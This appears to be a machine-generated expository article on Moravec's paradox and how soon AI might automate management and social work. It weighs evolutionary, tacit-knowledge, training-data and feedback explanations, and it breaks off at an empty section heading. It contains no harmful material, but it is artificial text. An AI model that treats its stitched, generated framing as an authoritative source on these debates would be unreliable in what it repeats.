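# Moravec's paradox and the automation of management and social work

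## What the paradox says and why management and social work test it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers have since used the idea to guess which work machines will take over first. Management and social work are a good test of such guesses because both consist largely of dealing with other people, which most of us do without thinking, yet forecasters expect machines to take them over at different times.

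The observation came from disappointing results in robotics. Moravec recounted in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

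Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and about level with a person in narrow fields of reasoning, such as chess or theorem proving. He judged it a million times less capable at perceiving and moving through the real world, and at the common sense that goes with it. The last figure seems to rest on an extrapolation from the human retina to the whole brain, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. But the differences are so large that the contrast would hold even if the estimates were far off.

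Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, had reached a similar view through work with the same sort of blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert began building in the late 1960s to stack children's building blocks. The robot needed hundreds of small programs to see, grasp, plan and check. Even the rule against taking blocks from the tower to build it higher, which children learn easily, turned out to be a problem in its own right. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," Minsky concluded. Minsky added that people notice simple mental processes that go wrong more than complex ones that run smoothly, so their quick guesses about which of their own abilities are simple deserve little trust.

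Minsky had already applied this to talk in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), arguing that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation must have most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. If that is right, the hours that a manager or social worker spends in conversation may be the hardest part of the day for a machine to copy, however little effort they seem to take.

### The landscape of human competence

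The 1988 sentence mentions perception and mobility but not dealing with other people. Moravec added that a decade later in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which describes a "landscape of human competence". The lowlands have labels such as "arithmetic" and "rote memorization", the foothills "theorem proving" and "chess playing", and the high peaks "locomotion", "hand-eye coordination" and "social interaction". In this landscape, everyone lives on the peaks, but reaching the lower ground takes effort, and only a few people work each patch of it.

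Moravec compares computer performance to a flood slowly covering this landscape. By his account, the flood reached the lowlands around 1950, when computers began to replace human calculators and record clerks, and it had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. Two recent results supported this. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought that at this rate the flood would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

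In this picture, height stands for how good people are at a task, and the water level stands for how good computers are. A task goes under when computers catch up with people. Moravec has the water rise evenly because he regards a computer as a universal machine whose potential extends uniformly over all tasks. Later readers have often interpreted height differently. The physicist Max Tegmark drew the landscape for a 2017 book, and according to the caption, which Thompson (2023) reproduces in *AI: The Great Flood*, elevation "represents difficulty for computers". This ranks tasks by how hard they are for machines instead of by how good people are at them, and the two rankings agree only if machine ability rises at the same rate everywhere.

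The passage also names social interaction as one of the peaks but gives no separate argument for it. It offers one evolutionary explanation for all the peaks, which is that human abilities are strong "in areas long important for survival." That explanation is plausible for reading a face or judging whether a stranger is angry, but it is less obviously true of running a budget meeting, which is also social interaction.

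### Three claims under one name

People who invoke Moravec's paradox may mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The boldest version of the paradox is that the harder a task is for humans, the easier it is for machines. *Playing With AI* (2026), a paper on how large language models handle the text adventure game *Zork*, presents it as a finding that tasks difficult for humans are often easier for AI, while recognizing objects, navigating spaces and understanding context remain hard. (A large language model, or "model" for short, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that produces text and can use software tools.)

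A weaker claim is that how hard a task is for people has little to do with how hard it is for machines. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, defends this version and argues that people believe the bolder one because surprising cases come to mind more easily than those that turned out as expected. For example, people rarely remark that single-digit sums are easy for both people and computers, or that finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is hard for both.

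Arvind Narayanan makes much the same objection at greater length in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Testing the bold claim would require taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. Narayanan says that nobody has done this and that it is unclear which sample would be fair. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, because programmers solve thousands of them a day. They also avoid tasks that look hopeless for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting stock prices. When those two corners of the graph are left out, the remaining points will slope downward.

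I find it hard to see how the bold claim can be defended against this objection, but it is weaker against a comparison of management and social work. People already do both jobs and machines can already do some of each, so the comparison does not depend on how one samples all conceivable tasks.

One reader of the forum post went further and doubted that difficulty is a single scale. The reader suggested that problems of any one kind can differ in difficulty by many orders of magnitude, and that the range from what people find easy to what they find very hard covers only a narrow band of that. Computers at any given time also have a narrow band, which shifts as the technology improves and seldom overlaps with the human one. Within one kind, problems may even have exactly the same order of difficulty for people and machines. A long sum, for example, is harder than a short one for both. The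 paradox then appears only when one compares different kinds of problem, which matters for jobs because a job mixes several kinds.

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI, takes a position in between. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil writes that difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI systems, but rejects the idea that the two are unrelated. Erdil argues that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, and that we would see a correlation if natural selection had not refined some human skills far more than others.

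The paradox can also be read as a forecast that the tasks people find hardest will be automated first. Narayanan points out that this would mean machines take over scientific research before folding clothes, and denies that the paradox has any such predictive power. Erdil does forecast from it, but measures tasks by how far the best people outdo the median person after the same amount of training, instead of by how hard the tasks feel. Erdil takes this gap as a rough sign of how little evolution has shaped the skill, and expects automation to come earlier where the gap is wider. Other authors call the gap performance variance.

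A forecast about jobs also has to predict when employers will use a machine, which neither of the other claims does. A machine may be able to do something for years before employers use it, so a prediction that the ability will come early can be right even if a prediction of early use is wrong. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than fifteen years before the public debate about them caught up.

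### What managers and social workers do

O\*NET OnLine, the public site of the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists seventeen tasks for general and operations managers. They review financial statements and sales reports, set prices, prepare staff schedules, monitor suppliers, establish policies with board members, and select, train and evaluate staff. Managers also seem to have more contact with people than this list of documents and decisions suggests. In survey answers on the same page, 86% report face-to-face discussions every day, 88% report being on the telephone every day, and 76% describe their contact with others as constant. The site also lists persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why) among the skills of the job.

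Social workers assess what a person or family needs and how much danger they are in. They visit people at home, counsel them, record what they have seen and decided, refer them to housing, treatment or benefits, and, where the law allows it, step in to protect a child or a vulnerable adult. The mix of tasks varies widely by job. A hospital social worker who arranges discharges may spend most of the week on the phone and at a computer, while a child protection worker may spend much of it driving and visiting families at home.

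| Kind of work | Managers | Social workers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Plan; allocate money, staff and materials; set prices and policies; decide | Assess need and risk; decide whether the law permits or requires a step to protect someone |
| Written | Read sales and financial reports; draw up schedules; answer e-mail | Record visits and decisions; write case reports; make referrals |
| Social | Supervise, coach, hire; negotiate; settle disputes | Interview and counsel; win the trust of people who may not want help; press a client's case with other agencies |
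| Physical | Walk the floor or the site; in a small shop, stock the shelves | Travel to homes; look at the rooms and the people in them; take a child to a safe place |

The sorting is rough, since many items belong in two rows. A manager's yearly evaluation of an employee starts as a judgment about performance, becomes a document and ends as a conversation that may go badly. A home visit is physical because somebody has to be there, but its purpose is partly to talk and partly to notice what nobody mentions. Even so, the table shows how the two jobs differ. Both have a full row of social tasks, but the manager's abstract row is longer, and the social worker's physical tasks would be harder to drop than the manager's.

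Economists deal with this kind of mixture by splitting jobs into tasks. A task is one piece of work, such as writing a case report, and an occupation is the bundle of tasks that one kind of worker does. O\*NET is useful here because it describes about 19,000 tasks across more than 900 occupations and marks some tasks as core to an occupation. Researchers rate each task and average the ratings over the occupation. This average is the occupation's exposure, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up.

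Studies use different criteria to rate tasks. For one widely used measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, raters judge in effect whether a model could halve the time a task takes. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, instead had models rate tasks on features that theory links to automation, such as performance variance, and gave core tasks double weight.

An exposure score does not forecast job losses, and it averages over differences between tasks. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and AI could do five of them completely and the other five not at all. It gets the same score as an occupation in which AI could do half of every task. Workers in the first might be left with only the other five tasks, perhaps with fewer colleagues, while those in the second might just work faster. The difference is considerable for a job that combines reports with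 home visits.

### The puzzle

Moravec places social interaction among the abilities that machines will master last, so both management and social work should be automated late. He drew that conclusion for management in 1991, and put "machines running the companies" in the last stage of the robots' development, after 2050. Yet Erdil, reasoning from the same paradox, expects substantial parts of high-level management to be among the first work that AI automates, although he expects people to keep the roles. Schaal's index also puts management among the most exposed of ten job categories.

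Part of the disagreement is over what management is. Erdil means running large organizations, which is a recent activity and one that people do with very uneven success. A manager telling a team that two of its members are leaving is doing something much older, and so is a social worker visiting someone at home. If the need for social skill limits automation, it should protect both jobs. If not, social work has less protection than Moravec's map suggests, and whatever remains would have to come from the visits, the law, or the wish of people in trouble to deal with a person.

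## How evolution might explain the pattern

Moravec explained the paradox by how the brain evolved. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of their brains became very efficient at both. We fail to notice how impressive this is because every human and most animals can do it. Deliberate reasoning, as in chess, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old by Moravec's estimate, and the parts of the brain that handle it are poorly organized for the job. People thought they were good at it because, before computers, they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

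The idea goes back to Moravec's early work on a robot that steered itself by camera. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) pointed out that image-forming eyes and complex nervous systems have evolved several times in animals that move about, but are absent from plants and animals that stay in one place. Most molluscs, for example, are slow and nearly blind, but the octopus and the squid are fast and have good eyes and large brains. Their eyes and brains evolved separately from ours, since the last ancestor we share with them was something like a worm with a few neurons. Moravec took this as a sign that moving through a varied world encourages general intelligence.

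The most quoted passage comes from *Mind Children*. It describes reasoning as "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of the physical world supports it. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador cites the passage to argue that getting from a machine as intelligent as a mouse to one that matches a human would take only a small further step. AI researchers still give much the same explanation. For example, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) traces the paradox to the skills that were most critical for survival.

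This explains only why people are good at walking and bad at long division. A forecast about machines also requires assuming that engineers will take longest to copy whatever natural selection spent longest refining, which does not follow automatically. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a set of notes on an early paper by Moravec, objected that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." Engineers can build wheels, for example, which no animal has.

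### The brain as a trained network

In a 2024 essay, Erdil tries to supply the missing step by treating the brain as a neural network, estimating its resources, and asking where it could still have an advantage over artificial networks.

The brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, counts each firing as roughly one multiplication and addition in an artificial network. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip that AI companies buy in large numbers. A person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds before the age of thirty, so everything they learn while growing up takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. According to Erdil, the largest AI models had passed 10²⁴ operations in training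 by about 2023.

Brains therefore do not seem to have an advantage in computing power. They do not have an advantage in data either, since models train on far more text than anyone could read. Zador makes a similar comparison for images. One system learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples, which a child could match only by asking a question every second for months.

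Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. If machines have at least as much of the first two and people still do some things better, the brain must have better algorithms for those things. But it does not have better algorithms for everything. Many models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them fairly accurately, which no human can do.

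This narrows the problem to where the brain's good algorithms come from and which tasks they cover. Erdil's answer relies on the size of the genome. Storing the strength of every synapse at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. At two bits per base pair, it should be closer to 750 megabytes, and *Lost in translation*, an article on the same mismatch, compares the genome to an old compact disc. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because the synapse strengths would take up more than 100,000 times as much space on either figure. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

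Erdil concludes that the genome cannot store a brain's knowledge and has room only for the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts. In AI terms, evolution searched for a good way to design and train a network, and the training itself happens within each person's lifetime. An insect's genome is large enough to specify how its hundred thousand neurons connect, but the human genome is far too small to do this for ours. For that reason, Moravec had similarly compared the human brain in 1998 to a block of marble that learning carves into shape.

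On this view, a skill is hard to copy only if it is old and being better at it made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Otherwise, natural selection could not have perfected the way people learn it. The skill must be old because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to a bacterium, can take hundreds of generations to spread to most of a laboratory population. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. General reasoning is too recent, and Erdil thinks that basic communication, although old, was under little pressure to improve until humans evolved.

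Erdil admits that the argument assumes there was room for improvement. If evolution had found the best possible design for an eye or a hand early on, the extra time would have made no difference. Erdil takes AI's poor performance on such tasks as evidence, though not decisive, that there was room. This is a little circular, since that performance is what the theory is supposed to explain.

### How much people know at birth

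Zador, who named the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck", argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours and a spider can hunt from birth. Some species of deer mice dig long, complicated burrows and others dig simple ones, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome can contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of every connection, and a short rule can describe a very large network.

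Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether such compression could preserve ability. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained a network 322 times smaller, representing the genome, to generate those connections from a label for each neuron. The generated network recognized 94% of digits correctly before it had any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. When they made the small network 1,038 times smaller than the original, the generated network still got 79% right.

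The knowledge that passed through the bottleneck was quite specific. Networks that started with the compressed knowledge of digits learned to recognize items of clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from nothing. Transfer worked better when the original task was harder. The first layers of a network for colour photographs gave a useful start on recognizing house numbers. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also reports that networks generated through such a bottleneck performed as well on two small problems as networks trained directly.

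Shuvaev and colleagues compressed their networks by a factor of a few hundred to a thousand, but they calculate that the wiring of the human cortex would take five or six orders of magnitude more information than the genome holds. Even so, these experiments show that a small genome can pass on knowledge as well as a way of learning, so Erdil's conclusion is too strong. The forecast can still hold, because people have a head start in evolutionarily old skills whether they inherit good learning methods, rough knowledge of the skills themselves, or some of each.

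### Why differences between people might predict automation

We can't directly observe how strongly natural selection acted on a skill such as bookkeeping, so Erdil uses performance variance, the gap between the best people and the median, as a substitute that can be estimated today. Strong selection over a long time should leave people with similar ability, because those who lacked the skill had few descendants. Genes don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but Erdil thinks they could easily make a mathematician ten times as productive as others.

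This would also explain why the paradox surprises people. We tend to judge how hard something is by how far the best performers surpass the median person or ourselves. By that measure, chess looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling our muscles, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

On these grounds, Erdil names four kinds of work that AI should partly or fully automate before others:

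- The abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research. These are new in evolutionary terms, and people in the field report large differences between typical and outstanding researchers. The main obstacle is a shortage of good training data.
- Software engineering, which is equally new and has far more data, because there are many more programmers than researchers and much of their code is public.
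- Art that needs no physical skill and whose audience does not insist on a human artist, such as novels, music and digital pictures.
- Substantial parts of high-level management, especially those that managers can do remotely.

Of the four, management is the most doubtful even for Erdil, who expects the data shortage to be especially severe there. People are kept in these posts for social and legal reasons, and Erdil expects AI to make them much more productive. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, whose work demands dexterity, are at the other end. Schaal's exposure index builds on this theory.

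The forecasts for mathematics and software have held up well. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) note that models now write and debug software and solve open problems in mathematics, while AI still "cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes." They conclude that Moravec's pattern holds in a new form. But by December 2024, progress in software was already fairly easy to predict, and one could have made the forecast for mathematics more simply, by extrapolating from AI's history without knowing anything about evolution. In a 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil pointed out that many AI milestones since 1950, such as chess and Go, had been feats of complex reasoning.

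The forecast for management is harder to reconcile with Erdil's other views. Epoch AI's summary of a podcast with Erdil lists agency (pursuing a goal through many steps without supervision) and common sense as the practical skills that are now difficult for AI under the paradox. Running a company takes a lot of both. Perhaps Erdil would say that AI will not reach the parts of the job that need these skills until later, but then the size of those parts is very important.

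The substitute itself may also be unreliable, since people may be alike in a skill simply because everyone practises it all day. Erdil tries to rule this out by comparing people with equal training, but that does not make different skills comparable, because nearly everyone has had decades of practice at conversation and hardly anyone has at chess. Writing, for example, is only a few thousand years old, so evolution cannot have done much for reading, yet where everyone goes to school most adults read fluently. Programs that could read most printed and typewritten text began to appear at the end of the 1980s, as Moravec recalls, which is earlier than the small differences between these adults would suggest.

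Large differences in skill between people can mislead too. Chief executives' results vary widely, but they also depend on the market, luck and company size, so they may exaggerate how much the skill varies. Surgeons and footballers presumably differ a great deal in skill as well, yet Erdil still expects surgery to resist automation because it needs dexterity. When the size of the gap and the age of the skill suggest different answers, Erdil goes by age. Erdil also says that the gap is only one signal among many and does not always work well.

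### Supervision and social work

Erdil's essay mentions neither social workers nor ordinary supervisors, but one can apply its two conditions to the pieces of their work.

| Piece of work | Is the skill old? | Did selection act on it strongly? | When to expect automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a large organization | No | No | Early |
| Draw up a shift schedule; write a case report; check whether a client qualifies for a benefit | No | No | Early |
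| Explain a decision; ask routine questions | Language is recent, simpler signalling is old | Little, according to Erdil | Early, if Erdil is right |
| Notice that an employee is afraid, or that a parent is hiding something | At least partly | Disputed | Late if selection was strong, otherwise early |
| Find the way through a cluttered home; carry a child out | Yes | Yes | Late |

The first two rows and the last one suggest fairly clearly that a supervisor's paperwork is about as exposed to automation as a director's planning, and that the physical part of home visits gives social workers some protection. But visits take up a small part of the week for many social workers, and the physical side is seldom the difficult part. The closest comparison in Erdil's essay is with teachers, who work in person but, Erdil says, do not need complex perception or movement. If social workers are like teachers,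 the evolutionary explanation gives little reason to think their work is protected.

Management and social work differ from office work mostly in how much they involve dealing with people, so the forecast depends on whether natural selection strongly favored that skill. Erdil doubts that it did. An animal that signals well gains little if other members of its species are bad at understanding signals, so there was not much pressure to improve. Erdil adds that computers already communicate with each other far better than people do, measured by how much information they can exchange.

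This seems reasonable for sending messages, but it is much weaker for reading people. An animal that can tell from a rival's posture that the rival is about to attack benefits whether or not the rival has the same skill, and even when the rival would rather hide its intentions. A social worker whose client is afraid of losing a child is in a similar situation, as is a manager whose employee is covering up a mistake. The speed at which computers exchange data has little bearing on this skill, because both computers are set up to make themselves understood.

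Many researchers who study the evolution of the mind think the pressure was strong. Flinn et al. (2005) describe the hypothesis that the brain is above all a "social tool", which evolved more to cope with other people than to hunt and gather. They single out language and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel) as skills best explained by social selection. If they are right about theory of mind, then by Erdil's own criteria social work and face-to-face supervision are much harder to automate than the comparison with teachers suggests.

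However, Flinn and colleagues also suppose that selection on language was strong. This does not fit the conclusion well, because models became fluent in English before robots could do housework. Either selection on language was weaker than they suppose, or strong selection makes a skill hard to copy only if it also lasted a very long time. Erdil thinks language is too recent for that, and the same may be true of the more elaborate forms of theory of mind.

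Most proposals about how these abilities arose place them late in evolution. Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, argues that the ability to share goals and attention with others originally evolved to help adults forage together. Tomasello and González-Cabrera, whose account Planer criticizes, trace it to groups that raised their young cooperatively. In either case, the ability probably evolved in the human line within the last few million years, whereas vision is hundreds of millions of years old.

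Another proposal is more relevant to child protection. Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* describes a model by Kidd and Piantadosi that links human intelligence to the demands of caring for helpless infants. The anthropologist Chet Sherwood calls it an extension of an old idea. Another anthropologist, Wenda Trevathan, thinks it oversimplifies how parents' intelligence relates to infants' survival, and Kidd and Piantadosi agree that it is only one part of a larger history. If the model is at least partly right, the ability to judge whether a baby is well cared for is among those that selection refined.

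The psychologist Cecilia Heyes would date mind reading later still. According to Sperber's *Instinct or gadget*, she holds that people share all their cognitive instincts with other primates, and that humans are special because of "gadgets" that they learn from each other and that culture has shaped. If mind reading is such a gadget, it is about as old as the cultures that teach it, and Erdil's theory would group it with recent skills such as chess. Sperber doubts that "instinct or gadget" is the right question.

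The evidence for an evolved social ability is strongest for face perception. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. People also have a cortical area specialized for faces, and damage to it permanently impairs face perception. Zador concludes that people inherit the scaffolding for recognizing faces and learn the particular faces. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like objects in the womb among the abilities that seem to be hard-coded. So a social worker's ability to notice an expression and feel that something is wrong is probably very old, but the ability to work out what the expression means, in a family with its own history and reasons to lie, may not be. I think this leaves Erdil's theory without a clear forecast for the social tasks in either management or social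 work, because its two conditions lead to different predictions for different parts of the same conversation.

### Whether reasoning can stand alone

The explanation so far assumes that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, which machines can acquire without the older ones. Narayanan doubts this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs such as STRIPS, which worked out the order in which to stack blocks. Such programs do well where the rules are complete, as in chess, but fail quickly when the situation departs from them. IBM's Watson likewise excelled in demonstrations but disappointed in real use. Open-ended reasoning requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may be impossible to learn without the foundation that animal brains built up over hundreds of millions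 of years.

Moravec's description of reasoning as a veneer strengthens this objection, as does Zador's view that language and reason may be easy to achieve "provided that the neural foundation is solid." When a director decides which of two departments should absorb the other, analyzing the spreadsheet may be the easy part, and the decision may rest on a sense of who will cooperate and who will quietly resist. If that sense comes from the older neural foundation, Erdil is wrong to expect much of senior management to be automated early, and managers and social workers have the same protection from automation.

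Recent models are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. They solve open problems in mathematics without having had a body, so at least some kinds of reasoning are possible without the ability to move. But mathematics has complete rules, and Narayanan would expect machines to succeed in such a domain. Models have also learned from text by people with bodies and families, so they may have acquired some of the foundation indirectly.

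Narayanan also disputes the prediction that evolutionarily old skills will be automated late. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, and recognizing objects is a very old and strongly selected skill. Yet performance rose sharply around 2012. The main ideas had existed since the 1980s, and the missing piece was the use of graphics chips. Narayanan warns that the same could happen in robotics at any time.

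Erdil can accept this, because the theory predicts an order and allows any gap to close as computing power grows. Erdil also tried to estimate how fast that might happen. Physical limits suggest that evolution's search for the brain's algorithms used far less than 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by early 2025. If the amount needed to match the brain is equally likely to fall anywhere between the developers' total and 10⁴⁵ on a logarithmic scale, and that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers would cover three of the remaining fifteen or so powers of ten, which gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. The calculation treats the brain's algorithms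 as one package, so it can't be used to predict whether reading a face will take longer to automate than planning a merger.

Narayanan would look for an explanation outside biology. AI may be limited in law because nobody can check millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, and in medicine because the knowledge it would need does not exist yet. Those limits apply to human experts too.

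## Tacit knowledge, training data and feedback as rival explanations

Much of the pattern that Moravec and Erdil explain by evolution also follows from how engineers build machines. A task is easier to automate when someone can write down its rules, when many examples of it exist, and when people can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. None of these conditions depends on how long ago the skill evolved. These explanations lead to much the same forecast as Erdil's for the paperwork of managers and social workers, but to nearly the opposite forecast for the high-level decisions that Erdil expects machines to take over early.

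### Rules that nobody can write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motorcar. Similarly, most people can pick out an acquaintance in a crowd, but few could describe the face well enough for a stranger to do it.

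The economist David Autor used this idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs computers had changed and which they had left alone. To automate a task with ordinary software, he writes, a programmer must first understand every step and then write a program that carries out those steps. This works for payroll, alphabetical lists and multiplication. Autor, Levy and Murnane had called such tasks "routine" in 2003, meaning that someone can state a complete set of rules for them, whether or not they are dull. Autor also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Employers therefore had a strong reason to give computers every task that had rules, and bookkeepers, clerks and workers on repetitive production lines lost ground. Tasks that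 needed flexibility, judgment and common sense stayed with people.

Autor's two examples of such tasks are developing a hypothesis and organizing a closet. People find the first hard and the second easy, so Moravec's paradox would imply that one is much harder to automate than the other, but Autor thinks both are hard to automate for the same reason. Jobs at both ends of the pay scale are full of such tasks, and Autor uses this to explain why employment grew among well-paid professionals and managers and among low-paid service workers, while it shrank in between.

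On the tacit knowledge account, computers take over payroll and benefit eligibility checks. Managers and social workers keep the rest of their work because they cannot list everything that makes a job candidate promising or a client's living room feel wrong. Autor expected computers to make this remaining work more valuable, and criticized journalists and expert commentators for overlooking that.

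The argument depends on programmers having to write the rules. Autor saw that this was changing, and described machine learning as an attempt to get around Polanyi's paradox by using human examples to infer the rules that people apply without understanding them. The attempt has largely worked. Nobody has written down a complete set of rules for English, yet models write it fluently. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one, although expert players often cannot explain why a move looks right.

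Tacit knowledge alone no longer makes a task safe from automation. A program that learns needs enough examples of people using the knowledge, and those examples have to include what the people were responding to. A novelist's sense of rhythm is tacit, but all of its results are on the page. A social worker might become worried because of a smell, a long silence and a child who stays close to the door, and then write in the file that the mother seemed anxious. A model trained on that file would get the conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

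### What there is to learn from

Models learned from what people had already put on the internet, including an enormous amount of prose and computer code. Code is especially useful because many programmers publish the whole history of a project, with each mistake, the correction and the discussion that led to it. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue from the fluency of models that a machine can learn to predict language from a large enough quantity of text alone, without a body or any link between the words and the things they refer to. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who criticizes the paradox.)

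Managers and social workers leave much less data to train on. Board minutes record what was decided, but seldom who gave way and why. A quarrel between two employees may produce one line in a personnel file or nothing at all. Social workers write up their home visits, but the law and professional ethics require them to keep those notes inside the agency.

Publicly available writing is also a poor sample of how managers and social workers make decisions. A great deal has been written about management, but much of it consists of memoirs, business-school cases and letters to shareholders, which often describe successes. In child protection, some of the most detailed public accounts are official reviews of cases in which a child died. In both fields, the writers already know how the decisions turned out. One exception is the e-mail of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. US regulators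 published about half a million messages, mostly from senior managers, and researchers still use them because so few comparable collections exist.

If a shortage of data is the main limit, AI should first take over the tasks in each job that resemble published text, such as reports, letters and summaries. Conversations and decisions should come later, and home visits last. Managers would be somewhat more exposed than social workers because more of their work is already done through documents and e-mail. Much of the shortage could disappear within a few years if employers recorded their meetings, agencies recorded visits and the law allowed developers to train on the recordings. Privacy law could also preserve the shortage indefinitely. The evolutionary explanation gives no reason for the timing of automation to depend on legislation.

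Scarce training data is less of an obstacle than it seems, because an agency can use its files without training a model on them. A model can read a family's entire record when a social worker asks about that family. But reading one record does not teach the model how such cases tend to turn out, as training on thousands of them could.

The data explanation also does not explain why a new social worker becomes reasonably competent after a few years of visits, which is a tiny amount of data by the standards of model training. This may be because everyone arrives with decades of practice at dealing with people, or because people learn this kind of thing from fewer examples, which is Erdil's point about the brain's algorithms. The amount of data needed depends on the learner, so the data and algorithm explanations overlap more than they first appear to.

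### Finding out whether the answer was right

Even a perfect record of what people did would not show whether they were right. Ma and Narayanan argue that learning from experience requires an external way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a method for reaching the better ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

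A task is verifiable if someone can check its result quickly and reliably. A mathematical proof in a formal computer language is about the purest example, because another program can check every step, however the model found the proof. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that the new results from OpenAI's system came with proofs that others could check independently, but warns that the general capacity to check AI systems is not keeping up with what they can do.

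A manager who chooses between two finalists for a job might see the new employee get a good rating a year later, but that rating depends partly on the team, the market and whoever gave it. The manager never finds out whether the other finalist, who now works somewhere else, would have been better. Even a company that kept careful records would learn slowly. If one hiring method succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 55% of the time, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 1,560 hires with each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 hires a year in total, that takes almost sixteen years.

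Feedback is worse in child protection. If a social worker leaves a child at home and the agency hears nothing more, the child may be safe, or nobody may have noticed the harm. If the social worker removes the child, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. The company in the example could assign its two methods at random, but an agency could not decide at random which children to remove. The most serious outcomes are also rare, so even a large agency has few to learn from.

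Developers can replace the slow result with a quicker substitute, such as a supervisor's opinion or whether anyone reports the family again within a year. The model then learns to predict the substitute. New reports, for example, depend partly on how closely teachers, doctors and neighbours watch a family. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Researchers could discover this because sepsis soon becomes obvious, whereas a similar failure in child protection could go unnoticed for years.

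Conversation gets much faster feedback than these decisions do. An angry employee or a frightened parent reacts within seconds, and developers already train models on people's ratings of the models' replies. If feedback matters most, models should become good at the conversations in both jobs before the judgments that depend on them. But a rating mainly shows whether someone liked a reply, and social workers and managers sometimes have to tell people things they do not want to hear.

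### Closed and open domains

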